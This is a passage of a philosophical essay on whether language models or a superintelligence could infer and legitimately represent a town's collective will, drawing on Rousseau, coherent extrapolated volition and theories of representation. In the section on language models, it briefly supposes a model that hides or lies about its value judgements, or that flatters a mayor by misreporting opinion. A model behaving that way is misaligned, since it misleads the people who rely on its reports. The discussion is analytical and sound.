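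So Mackie seems to be right about most choices between a few well-known options. A perfectly informed model could usually identify one that a majority prefers to each of the others. The blog post *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* reasonably cites the minimum wage as a policy whose popularity few would doubt. But calling the majority-preferred option the town's will assumes that head-to-head majorities are the right test, and a supporter of the Borda count would disagree.

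### Rousseau's general will

Both Riker and Mackie start from people's preferences. Rousseau thought a community's will was a different sort of thing. In *The Social Contract* (1762), book II, chapter 3, he separates the general will from the will of all and writes that the general will "considers only the common interest". He adds that if you take away the pluses and minuses that cancel out among the private wills, the general will is what remains.

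In the town, the haulage firm wants a bypass because it would save money, and the dog walker opposes it because she would lose her walk. Once such private interests cancel out, a wish that nearly everybody shares might remain, such as for children to be able to cross the high street safely. Rousseau doesn't explain how to subtract these interests, but he says that well-informed citizens would get the right answer if they didn't communicate with one another. Azuma relies on this passage.

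Scholars disagree about whether the general will is a fact that citizens try to discover or something they make by deciding together. Rousseau's writing supports both views. In book IV, he writes that a vote asks citizens whether a law agrees with the general will, and that those who lose learn they were mistaken. They could be mistaken only if the general will existed before the vote. But in book II, he writes that even a wise lawgiver, who drafts laws for a people, cannot impose them, and that only a free vote can assure anyone that the draft agrees with the general will.

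If the general will is a fact, a model could in principle infer it from text. Riker's first definition of populism describes something similar, computing the general will by consulting citizens who think only of the common interest. But most comments about the bypass mix the common interest with private complaints, so the model would have to separate them. Researchers would also have no way to check its answer. They can test a model's account of the will of all against a survey, but no survey measures the general will unless respondents put their own interests aside.

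Kim (2024), in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, is nevertheless hopeful. Majority voting often overrides minorities, and politicians serve parties and interest groups, but Kim thinks an AI could be impartial and find policies that everyone could accept. Kim adds that somebody would first have to verify that the system collects opinions fairly and that the result really is the general will. This would be difficult, especially since Kim also describes the general will as a moral ideal that nobody can find in the empirical world. If so, more data about residents would not reveal it, and any model output presented as the general will would depend on a moral theory that came from the developers or the training text.

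If citizens make the general will by deciding together, no text written beforehand can contain it, for much the same reason that *Beyond Personhood* gives. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau’s “General Will” and AI*, is closer to this reading. He worries less about whether AI can find the general will than about whether people will still be able to form one. He identifies four threats: private companies take over public debate, technology individualises what people do, personal and collective will both weaken, and the result could be technological despotism. He proposes education about AI, platforms for public participation, and a public say in how societies use AI.

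According to Ingham (2013), Pettit argues that the discursive dilemma is a particular problem for Rousseau's direct democracy. An assembly that votes on one law after another may end up with laws that no single set of reasons could justify. A people that forms its will by voting therefore also needs a way to notice and revisit contradictions. A chatbot that answers each resident separately doesn't give the town a chance to do that.

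### A model uses a rule even if nobody chose one

A model that gives one answer to "What does the town want?" has in effect used a rule to turn 1,000 rankings into one option. The rule can vary with the wording of the question and the model's settings. If the model always gives the most common first choice, its answer is the bypass, which 350 residents rank first. If a resident asks only about the bypass and no change, the accurate answer is no change, which 650 prefer. If she asks only about the ban and no change, the accurate answer is the ban. Three neighbours who each asked one of these questions could reach different conclusions about what the town wants, even though each got an accurate answer.

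A model with access to its earlier answers may avoid such contradictions by keeping new answers consistent with old ones. The order of the questions would then influence its answers, as the agenda influences the council's decisions.

The council could instead tell the model which rule to use, or ask for the winner under several. This is better because residents can then argue about the rule. But even when several rules pick the same winner, a majority may prefer another option. In the 350–330–320 town, the bypass has the most first choices and the highest Borda count, with 1,020 points to the ban's 1,010 and no change's 970. It also wins a runoff by 670 to 330 after no change drops out. Yet 650 of the 1,000 residents prefer no change to the bypass.

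### Answers that avoid a single verdict

One response is to stop asking a model for a verdict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three kinds of output that don't require one. In Overton pluralism, the model gives an answer that covers the range of reasonable views. In distributional pluralism, it gives each view in proportion to that view's share of the population. In steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint the user specifies.

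An answer that covers the range of opinion would set out the case for the bypass, the ban and no change. Councillors could use it to prepare for a debate, and views with few supporters would still be included. But councillors couldn't tell from it whether six people or 600 hold a view.

The model's full distribution shows that 35 percent of residents put the bypass first, 33 percent the ban and 32 percent no change, but the town still has to choose one. If the council asks the model for one answer and acts on it, it is running a lottery, as if it had drawn one resident's ballot at random. Dowding notes that people can manipulate every voting system except such a lottery. It also gives each minority a chance of winning in proportion to its size. But a lottery can't find a compromise, because an option that every resident ranked second would never win. It would also let one draw decide on a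 road that will last for fifty years.

A steerable model can describe the lorries from the viewpoint of a shopkeeper who relies on deliveries, then from the dog walker's. That works well when people want advice for themselves, because they don't all need the same answer. But when the council has to make one decision, somebody must choose the viewpoint, and that choice may well determine the outcome. Councils can use all three outputs before a vote, and in generative social choice people also judge statements drafted by a model, but the decision still needs a rule.

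### People who lose every time

People accept majority rule more easily when they expect to win some of the votes. Suppose the town votes on ten questions and splits 60–40 on each. If the same 600 people win every time, the other 400 lose all ten votes. If the majority on each question is unrelated to the majorities on the others, about 95 percent of residents win at least four. In both cases, the average resident wins six of the ten votes, and the poll results for each question are the same.

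A model could therefore match every poll and still not show whether the town has a permanent minority. It would also need to reproduce which opinions tend to be held by the same people. Bang and colleagues found that current models greatly overstate how closely people's opinions on different issues are related, so a simulated town would tend to have larger permanent minorities than the real one.

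Even if a model correctly identified a permanent minority, that would not settle how the majority should treat it. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town where 80 percent of people are Catholic and 10 percent are Muslim. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on everything people build, it will probably refuse. Masley calls this homogenizing democracy, which assumes that the majority holds the true values and that dissenters should go along with them. He prefers pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed and stops them from imposing a way of life on one another. He sees the demand that AI models voice majority opinion as a form of homogenizing democracy.

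Dowding's drinks example suggests that strength of feeling doesn't settle such cases, though a defender of aggregation could argue that the model should count it. The Muslims probably care far more about the mosque than most Catholics do about stopping it. But in the drinks example, the five business people might be alcoholics who crave beer more than the theologians mind going thirsty, and most of us would still side with the theologians. Dowding thinks liberals protect people in this position by giving them special rights, which take the matter out of ordinary voting.

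Somebody then has to decide which matters deserve that protection, and a record of everyone's preferences doesn't contain the answer. The council could ask residents whether the mosque should go to a vote, but the same 80 percent would decide that too.

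## Could a more capable system work out what people would want on reflection?

A much more capable AI system could allow for the skew of the web as a careful historian allows for Cicero's outsized share of surviving Latin. She knows who he was, whom he hoped to impress and how many Romans left no surviving writing. The system might likewise work out that one resident wrote forty of the comments about the bypass, that the haulage firm's staff wrote ten more, and that people in the flats above the shops, who breathe the fumes, rarely post. It could then estimate what the silent residents think, and even what everyone would want after reading the traffic study and talking it over. If so, the skew matters only for weak models, which reproduce it instead of correcting for it.

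This argument covers three tasks: estimating what people think now, correcting for people who left little text, and working out what people would want after reflection. Capability helps with each to a different degree.

Greater capability clearly helps with estimating current opinion. A better model can recognise sarcasm, spot one author behind three usernames and tell a complaint about lorries from a complaint about the council. Larger models' estimates of how opinion divides already tend to be more accurate, although they still contain substantial errors. Where people have written freely and at length, there is no obvious reason for this improvement to stop.

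### The limit of evidence

Correcting for silent people is harder. In the earlier example, a town of 1,000 adults produced 100 comments in favour of the bypass and 25 against. Those comments are consistent with any level of support from 10 percent, if the 875 adults who wrote nothing all oppose the road, to 97.5 percent, if they all favour it.

As before, an evenly split town whose supporters post more fits as well as a town with 80 percent support. Bayes' rule shows how far the comments should move an analyst who is trying to decide between the two:

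odds after reading = odds before reading × P(comments | split town) / P(comments | 80 percent town)

Each town would produce these comments with practically the same probability, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds barely change. An analyst who thought the two towns equally likely before reading the comments should still think so afterwards. A system with a thousand times the computing power would reach the same answer, because that answer is correct given these comments.

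A defender can reply that a capable system would be trained on much more than these comments. Suppose its training data also includes the arguments in forty other towns that later held referendums on a bypass, where supporters were four times as likely as opponents to post. The system could then divide this town's 100 favourable comments by four, get 25, and estimate that the town is probably split evenly. A good model could find many such patterns that no pollster has noticed.

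But the estimate depends on the assumption that this town resembles the others. If the haulage firm employs a fifth of the residents here, opponents may be unusually careful about what they post, in which case true support would be below half. An anonymous survey could reveal that, while more thought about the same comments might only suggest which question to ask. For people who live under heavy censorship, there may be no free vote or trustworthy survey anywhere from which a model could learn how silence relates to opinion.

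### Coherent extrapolated volition

Someone has to define reflection before a system can work out what people would want on reflection. The best-known definition comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked what goal people should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

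Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition", he wants box B. Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish they were, and had grown up further in the company of others.

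In the town, a resident might stop supporting the bypass if she knew that most of the lorries were delivering to shops on the high street. If she thought faster, she might see that restricting deliveries to the early morning would deal with her complaint and cost far less. If a man opposes the road because he can't stand the councillor who proposed it, but wishes he were less spiteful, the system would count the view he would hold if he were less spiteful. Growing up further together means the system also predicts how people would change through years of living and arguing with one another.

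The system then acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky says a firm preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent, so this isn't a majority vote. He gives a wish less weight the more unpredictable it is (spread), the more it contradicts itself (muddle) and the harder it would be to explain to the person as they are today (distance). These discounts weaken reasons to act more than reasons to hold back. A wish that residents would acquire only after decades of reflection might be enough to save the meadows, but would need much wider agreement to get a road built. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

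Yudkowsky soon had second thoughts about the rules for measuring agreement, because they might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He wanted that design to serve mainly as a starting point, which would work out what system people's extrapolated selves would prefer and could then replace itself. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later statement of the idea, calls it much too difficult to be the goal of the first such AI anyone builds.

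Yudkowsky imagines a detailed model of each person's mind, perhaps from a complete reading of the brain, so the proposal doesn't depend on web text and would include residents who never post. He also suspects that a system could predict a population's views better than an individual's. It might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with a proposition, without being sure about any one of them. He adds that even a crude model based on very little information might get some things right.

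A more capable system could plausibly work out wishes that nearly everyone shares. It could infer that the people in the flats above the shops don't want lead in their water, even if none of them had commented on it. It is much less plausible that it could work out what they would want for the bypass, because the residents who did write about it disagree with each other.

### Doing what is right, or blending what people want

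The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed Yudkowsky's idea and some alternatives in a 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of one chapter, one alternative is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to find out what that is. If it can't find suitable moral truths, it falls back on extrapolated volition or shuts itself down. Such an AI would not represent anybody, because it would leave the meadows to the newts if morality required it, even if every resident still wanted the road after full reflection. Bostrom also describes a compromise, in which the AI chooses, from the morally permissible actions, what people would want on reflection.

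Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objected to the extrapolation itself. Yudkowsky had written that if Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by this if he hated less, then the murder is not part of Fred's volition. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) changes the example so that Fred decides to marry Susie, and the AI discovers that he would not if he understood his own motives. Goertzel would be extremely wary of an AI that imposed this conclusion on him, and he thinks most people would feel the same. He writes that it is part of being Fred to find out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way.

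Goertzel's alternative uses what people want and believe now. It searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and as similar as possible, on average, to the sets that people hold. Somebody has to choose how to measure each of these properties. Suppose three residents want at most 0, 10 and 100 lorries a day on the high street. A limit of 10 minimises the average distance from their wishes, a limit of about 37 minimises the average squared distance, and a limit of 50 minimises the maximum distance. Goertzel regards this flexibility as an advantage, and suspects that Yudkowsky's scheme would have just as many settings if anyone specified it as precisely.

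An AI that takes people's wishes as they are will also include the hateful ones. A commenter on *A review of proposals toward safe AI*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, complained that Goertzel's method would include, unmodified, people's wishes for other groups to die. Goertzel accepts that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's would. He suggests counting only the goals and beliefs that people show in a reflective frame of mind. This would exclude those they show in a rage, but it brings back a little of the idealising he objected to.

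According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel restated the idea as blending in 2012 because people confused aggregation with averaging. A blend would be a new plan that keeps what mattered most to each side, rather than an average of their positions. One example is a freight depot outside the town, with small vans making the deliveries. Everyone has to agree that the blend keeps enough of their own view, so this version still needs people to judge the result.

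### Would reflection settle the matter?

A person's conclusion may depend on the order in which she hears the arguments. Suppose a resident will hear about children's asthma, the meadows and the cost. If four of the six possible orders would leave her in favour of the bypass and two against it, there may be no single answer to what she would want on reflection. Goertzel makes the point with the example of Fred, who could become many different future Freds. Anyone who averages them must choose a kind of average, and that choice could determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

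Yudkowsky anticipated this, and his notion of spread is meant to deal with it. The system should record that the resident could go either way and leave the question open until she has made up her own mind. That is a good answer, but it means the system can settle fewer questions for people if their conclusions often depend on the order in which they happen to consider things.

Different people may not converge either. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to hope they would. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, which better knowledge would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, while wishes for everybody's good add up. But he accepts that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, and insists that programmers must not force an answer.

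According to Arbital, people can be expected to agree that they don't want a runaway AI to turn them into paperclips, and to disagree about pizza toppings, which the AI should leave alone. People would probably disagree about the bypass too, so by that standard the AI should also leave it alone. After enough reflection, every resident might want children to cross the high street safely. But the haulage firm's owner and the dog walker could know all the facts and still prefer different ways of achieving that, so the council would learn little.

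People might also converge on something cruel. Yudkowsky concedes that 80 percent of humanity might vote, even after extrapolation, to take away the other 20 percent's say. He still refuses to build in a bill of rights, because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. Arbital proposes giving the project's contributors a veto, based on their extrapolated wishes. If they reject the result, the system runs again without the parts of each person's extrapolated self that would ignore other people's welfare if given the power. This would give the contributors more say than anyone else, although they could only accept or reject the result.

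Minorities get some protection if the system gives more weight to strong wishes, but that depends on how it does so. One method has representatives of different views bargain, and picks a dictator at random if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. Suppose 99 percent of people would create a heaven worth 1 point to each ordinary person, while 1 percent sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. An ordinary person would value the lottery at:

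0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is worse than getting nothing, so the ordinary 99 percent would give up everything they had to avoid the lottery. The cruel 1 percent would then control the future, even though nobody's wishes had been misread. With a different fallback, the 1 percent might get nothing. So even with perfect knowledge of everyone's considered wishes, somebody would still have to choose the bargaining rules, just as the council has to choose a voting rule.

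### Whose reflection, and who checks it?

Somebody must also decide whose minds the system starts from. Arbital suggests everyone now alive, including young children and uncontacted tribes, but not animals or the dead. Its reasons are partly practical, since "everyone alive" is a simple rule that people could agree on, and the dead can't withdraw their support. If the living would decide after reflection that animals should count, the system could add them later.

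A commenter on the page doubts that this line is so natural. Someone old-fashioned might want equal weight for everybody who has ever lived, a rich woman might want weight in proportion to present influence, and a mother of many children might want to count future generations. Yudkowsky himself admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". In the town, the council could count registered voters, schoolchildren, shop workers who commute from elsewhere, and the people who will live there when the road is fifty years old. It could start with the voters and let their extrapolated selves decide about the others, but those voters would still lose influence if they gave commuters a say.

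The people concerned would also struggle to check the result. A resident can read the traffic study to check a system's prediction that she would then oppose the bypass, but she can't check a prediction of what she would want after fifty years of moral growth. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* points out that the extrapolated values might be ones nobody would endorse today.

Yudkowsky replies that real moral progress would horrify people too. The America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Their horror would not have shown that the future was wrong. But a mistake in the system could horrify people just as much, so they would need some way to tell a mistake from progress.

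One possible check on such a system is a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Arbital illustrates the difficulty with ancient Greeks who build the system. If they look at the outcome, they may cancel it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse to look on principle, they may miss a programming error that destroys them. Everyone else would have to trust the judge. Yudkowsky guesses that showing people the system's reasoning would harm them, because they should work out their own philosophies. He also denies that the system would have any moral authority, and says he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it.

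He sets a much stricter rule for dealings between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. A council with a chatbot is in the politician's position. It could reasonably use predictions that residents can test, such as how many would change their minds on learning that the lorries are mostly making deliveries. Predictions further from residents' current views would be more informative if correct, but harder to test.

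### Do language models already know what people value?

In 2004 no software understood people well enough to attempt any of this. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had since solved more of the problem of specifying human values than researchers at MIRI acknowledged. Yudkowsky had once illustrated this problem with a wish to get your mother out of a burning building. If you wish only for her to be further from the building, a genie may grant the wish by throwing her out. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally understood what people meant by such requests and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

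Barnett's claim was about what MIRI called value identification, which means producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. Nate Soares of MIRI had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thought developers would soon be able to do it by asking a language model. He considered it important that the model gives its judgements openly, because a system that merely understood human values could lie about them or not reveal them.

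According to Barnett, the reply is that MIRI never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, look at some humans and figure out what it needed to know. Barnett agreed that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares, but maintained that MIRI had considered both problems hard. Much of the dispute was therefore about what MIRI used to believe. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

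A year later, Barnett restated his main point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually do what their users intend instead of following instructions with disastrous literalness. This is better evidence than correct answers to ethical questions, because a model that follows a user's intention is acting on what it has understood. But a model can reliably help one person with everyday tasks and still not act on human values when nobody has asked it for anything. A rough grasp of those values may also be enough for giving advice but fail in a much more powerful system, which could bring about outcomes unlike any people have judged before.

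Barnett's standard is also lower than the one a collective will requires. Nearly everybody agrees about the mother in the burning building, so a model can learn the answer from almost any sample of human writing. But that common sense isn't enough to determine whether the town's residents want the bypass, because the answer depends on facts about particular people who may have written nothing.

A model that correctly predicts what people would want on reflection might still not act on that prediction. Suppose it correctly predicts that 70 percent of residents would want the bypass. Its developer's rules requiring balance may keep it from recommending anything, and if its training rewarded it for pleasing users, it may tell a mayor who dislikes the road that opinion is divided. A council that only wants advice needs a model that reports honestly, whether or not it cares what the town wants,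 and the council can test some of those reports with a survey.

But if a system had the power to build the road, its motives would determine what happened. Yudkowsky's design was supposed to ensure that the system acted on what it knew people would want. In a message to a mailing list in June 2004, he explained that the collective volition would be the same function that makes decisions about the AI's own code, rather than something external that the AI tries to satisfy. Developers of language models have no comparable design.

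## Would an accurate model have the authority to speak for a population?

Suppose a model's figures showed exactly how the town's 1,000 adults divide over the bypass, and everyone had agreed on a rule for turning their views into one choice. Someone applies the rule to the figures and announces that the town wants the bypass. A council vote for the bypass would commit the town to building it, but it is much less clear that anyone would have to act on this announcement, even though it is correct.

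*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes two political meanings of "represent". One is acting for others, as a solicitor acts for a client. The other is portraying something as something, as a cartoonist might portray the town as a lorry park. An accurate model could give the council an excellent portrait of the town, but accuracy alone would not give it the authority to act for the town.

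### Pitkin's four views

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin set the terms of the modern debate in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She distinguished four views of what a representative is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*.

Formal representation depends on how a representative gets her position and whether people can hold her to account. Residents authorise a councillor by electing her, and they can vote her out. On this view, a lazy councillor represents the town as fully as a diligent one. Descriptive representation depends on resemblance, so a council represents residents better if its members look like them, share their interests or have had similar experiences. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them, as they might accept a mayor in a ceremonial chain. Substantive representation depends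 on what the representative does, judged by whether the results serve people's interests.

An accurate model could reflect the range of opinion among 1,000 adults better than nine councillors could, which is one part of descriptive representation. But it would resemble the residents only in their opinions, since it wouldn't breathe the fumes or pay for the road. On the substantive view, its figures would help anyone trying to serve the residents, though theorists disagree about whether people's interests are simply what they say they want. On the symbolic view, the model represents the residents if they accept it as their voice, which they might do even if its answers were wrong. On the formal view, it doesn't represent them, because nobody appointed it and they can't dismiss it.

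Resembling people doesn't give anyone the right to act for them. A woman's neighbour may agree with her about everything, but he still can't sell her house or cast her vote. Pitkin never explained how the four views fit together, so a defender of the model could claim success on the descriptive view alone, but that wouldn't show that the model has the right to speak for the population.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Representation, Responsive and Indicative* (2010), distinguishes two kinds of representative. A random sample of residents is an indicative representative, because it resembles the residents and its views are therefore evidence of theirs. A councillor who wants to keep her seat is a responsive one. She answers to the residents, so their views are evidence of what she will do.

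An accurate model is indicative by definition. Suppose half of the bypass's supporters change their minds after seeing a new cost estimate. A responsive councillor would hear from them and probably change her position, while a model trained last year would keep giving last year's answer. If its developer retrained it every night, its answers would follow the residents' views, but the residents still wouldn't control it, because the developer could stop retraining it at any time.

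### What the authors of web text agreed to

A defender might say that people authorised the model when they chose to publish their opinions. John Locke argued similarly in the seventeenth century that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

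People who wrote on the web have a stronger objection than Hume's passenger, who at least knows that he is on a ship. A resident who complained about lorries in 2013 could not have known that a company would train a language model on her complaint. Someone who posts today may well know, but she has little control over how her post is used. The owner of a website can ask companies not to crawl it, but people who comment there have to accept the owner's decision. Reddit, for example, has sold AI companies access to its users' posts.

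Even if people clearly consented to a model being trained on their writing, that would not authorise it to speak for them. A novelist who sells the film rights to her book lets the director use her words, but she doesn't appoint him to speak for her on anything else. To authorise a representative, people have to do something they understand as giving someone the job of speaking for them.

A more promising defence is that many people speak for others without having been elected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions charities, international bodies and lobbyists, and cites Andrew Rehfeld's theory that someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. On this theory, the model would represent the town if the council accepted its answers as speaking for the town. But a dictator's ambassador would also represent his country, provided that other governments accepted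 him. The theory explains how a model might come to function as the town's representative without the residents having any say, which is a reason for caution more than a justification.

### What the losing side can accept

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) judge such proposals by six values that democratic institutions serve. They mostly discuss systems whose participants volunteer their own statements or survey answers, including AI proxies that would vote on a person's behalf. A model trained on web text has a weaker claim to authority, because the people who wrote the text didn't know it would be used this way.

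Three of the six values concern what people are owed regardless of the outcome. Equality means that every citizen has an equal right to help control political power. Authorisation means that those who hold power got it from the citizens and must answer to them. Participation matters because taking part in politics can itself be part of a good life. Perfect accuracy would not advance any of these values. The model would reflect all 1,000 residents equally, but none of them would have any control over it.

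The other three values concern what democracy achieves. Lazar and Manuali put most weight on conciliation, which means getting people with opposed interests to live together. The people who lose a decision need a reason to accept it, and a simple procedure they can inspect gives them one. Suppose the council builds the bypass because a model puts support at 520 to 480. If a referendum had produced that result, the dog walker could demand a recount, and her allies could have watched the original count. With the model, she has only the council's word that it works. Lazar and Manuali add that a different random seed might have changed the result, and that people have good reason to tamper with such a system when the stakes are high.

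The council could partly answer this objection by publishing the model, the prompt and the seed, so that anybody could repeat the calculation. The dog walker could then check for tampering, but she still couldn't follow how billions of numbers produced 520 instead of 480. Juries don't explain their verdicts either, but a defendant can challenge jurors, hears the same evidence and can appeal. The surest way to convince the dog walker that the figure is right would be to hold the referendum.

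Lazar and Manuali's next value, transformation, is the chance for people to change their political preferences by dealing with others. They object that a proxy trained on someone's initial answers treats her preferences as fixed. Developers could partly fix that by asking her again later, or perhaps by predicting how she would change. But Lazar and Manuali think that meeting opponents, seeing the matter from their side and adjusting one's views is valuable in its own right. Even if a model accurately predicted a conversation between the dog walker and a mother from the high street, neither of them would have that experience.

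The last value is collective intelligence, which means making better decisions by drawing on what many people know. Lazar and Manuali argue that political conflict brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and that participants in public life sometimes propose something new instead of a midpoint between existing views. For example, a lorry driver at a public meeting might mention that his satnav sends him down the high street and that a call to the mapping company could fix it. A model could not have learned this from text if he had never written it down.

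These objections differ in strength. Better models might contribute more to collective intelligence, for instance by finding the satnav problem in another town's records. But greater accuracy can't answer the objection about authorisation, which is that nobody authorised the model to speak for the population. Lazar and Manuali still think language models could have a place in politics by helping citizens find information, cope with an unfamiliar language and take part in better online debates, as long as decisions are made through a fair and simple procedure.

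### Machines in office

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 IE University survey in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Britain. On Pitkin's symbolic view, such support goes some way toward giving a model authority. But people who support replacing some politicians with a hypothetical machine may not accept a particular company's model making a decision about a particular road.

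Lechterman sees the appeal of an AI politician, since a machine doesn't get tired and is hard to bribe. But he objects that politicians do much more than state positions and cast votes. They also negotiate compromises, manage staff and meet people with all sorts of problems, which he thinks no chatbot could do without human supervision. He allows that a more advanced AI agent might do all of it, perhaps better than most humans, so this objection weakens as agents improve.

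To test theories of why democracy is valuable, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI ruler that reads everything anyone has ever digitised. It corrects for the biases in that material, consults data on what citizens want, and then follows its own judgement about justice and the common good. If democracy is good only because it produces good results, people would be obliged to hand power to an algocrat that produced better ones. Other philosophers value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, whereas a king ranks above his subjects. But an algocrat would not live among citizens or enjoy any privileges, so Lechterman doubts that this argument rules it out either.

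The remaining argument is that people need to see their society as something they made themselves. They might feel alienated under the algocrat even if it always served their interests. Lechterman isn't sure how much this matters, and he suspects that many people would tolerate the alienation in return for much less injustice.

He may give up on equality too quickly. An algocrat wouldn't rank above its citizens socially, but some people would own its computers, choose its training text and decide when to replace it. Those people would have far more power than their neighbours, and any real model raises the same problem.

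In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) question whether language models adequately understand what a public office is. When a judge says "I sentence you to ten years", the words have force because of who is speaking and under what authority. The same words have no such force when a commenter types them on a forum, but pretraining treats both as text to predict. Ceresa and Ceresa argue that models therefore learn how officials talk without learning the roles, responsibilities, relationships and purposes that make official speech count.

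To test this, Ceresa and Ceresa gave three small models 100 everyday scenarios, such as a child falling over in a park. Each scenario appeared twice with one word changed, for example from "communal" to "independent". The difference in the model's internal activity gave them a scale, with 0 at the independent end and 1 at the civic end. They then used 35 scenarios without any such word to see where each model fell by default. Llama-2-13b-chat scored −0.05 for role, 0.15 for purpose, 0.22 for responsibility and 0.81 for relationship. On a similar scale for honesty, it scored 0.71. They conclude that developers have trained honesty into models but neglected civic roles.

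That is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. The models are old and small, and it isn't obvious that a child's fall in the park calls for a civic response. The honesty scale also has different endpoints from the others, so the scores are hard to compare. But the example of the judge doesn't depend on the experiment. Even a model that understood public office perfectly would not hold office, just as a law professor who knows exactly how to pass sentence can't send anybody to prison.

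### Are elected representatives any better?

Defenders of the model can fairly compare it with politicians, who often represent their voters poorly, as Lazar and Manuali concede. Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American politicians for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* and found that state-level politicians in both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. An accurate model would have corrected those estimates.

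Politicians' ignorance of what people want is a strong objection to the view that they deserve their authority because they know it. But if their authority comes from something else, their ignorance is a reason for them to consult the model rather than a reason to replace them with it.

Elections also leave many people out. Turnout in English council elections is often only about a third. If 340 of the town's 1,000 adults vote and the winner gets 150 votes, she represents everyone in her ward with the support of 15 percent of the adults. The model would take account of all 1,000. But the 660 who stayed at home could have voted, can vote against her next time, and have a right to her help either way. People whose opinions the model takes into account can't vote against it and have no right to its help.

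Non-voters are an obvious constituency for an AI representative, since nobody else can easily claim to speak for them. Denmark's Synthetic Party, with its chatbot Leader Lars, tried to represent them. The Local's *Could next party in Danish parliament be led by AI?* (2022) puts them at roughly 15 percent of Danes, while other reports put them at 20 percent. The party believed non-voters had abstained in 2019 because no traditional party appealed to them. Its creator, Asker Staunæs, said its programme represented "the political visions of the everyday person".

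A new party in Denmark needs about 20,000 signatures to get on the ballot, which provided a simple test of whether people wanted this representative. According to Dataconomy, the Synthetic Party had 11 as the November 2022 election approached. Roughly 650,000 eligible Danes had not voted in 2019, so even if all 11 signatures came from that group, the party had signatures from only about one in 59,000 of them. It did not get on the ballot. Even if it had, Leader Lars would not have been listed as a candidate, according to Mezha's *The Danish political party named Synthetic Party is led by artificial intelligence* (2022), so people would have held any seats the party won.

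The 11 signatures are weak evidence about the party's policies, because the party was a small art project that most Danes had probably never heard of, and people who don't vote are unlikely to sign forms for political parties. The signatures are much better evidence about authorisation, because non-voters had an official way to accept the party's offer to speak for them and almost none used it.

### How a public could authorise a model

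Under these arguments, a public could still choose to give a model authority. People already accept some decision-makers whom nobody elected. In 2004, British Columbia's government had an assembly of about 160 residents, mostly chosen by lot, recommend a voting system for the province. Residents accepted the assembly as a reasonable way to draft a proposal, but its plan still had to pass a referendum. In 2005, the plan won 57.7 percent of the vote, short of the 60 percent the government required.

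The law can even give authority to something that resembles nobody. When two candidates tie in a British council election, the returning officer draws lots, and the result is binding because everyone is subject to a rule, set beforehand, that makes it so. A town could likewise vote to let a model settle some question. The model's answer would then have authority even if it were inaccurate, because that authority would come from the town's rule rather than from the model's training text.

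A vote like that would need to define the model's task. For example, the council might ask residents to let one named version of a model choose the sites of new bus shelters for a year, using a published prompt and counting rule. A mandate to "speak for the town" would be too vague, because nobody could tell when the model had exceeded it.

Residents would also need a way to contest the model's answers. For example, any 50 of them might be able to force a council vote on a shelter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the work of the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who notes that accountability can mean either explaining one's decisions or facing punishment for them. A model can write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. So people would need to be able to challenge the decision itself, using evidence that the model didn't produce.

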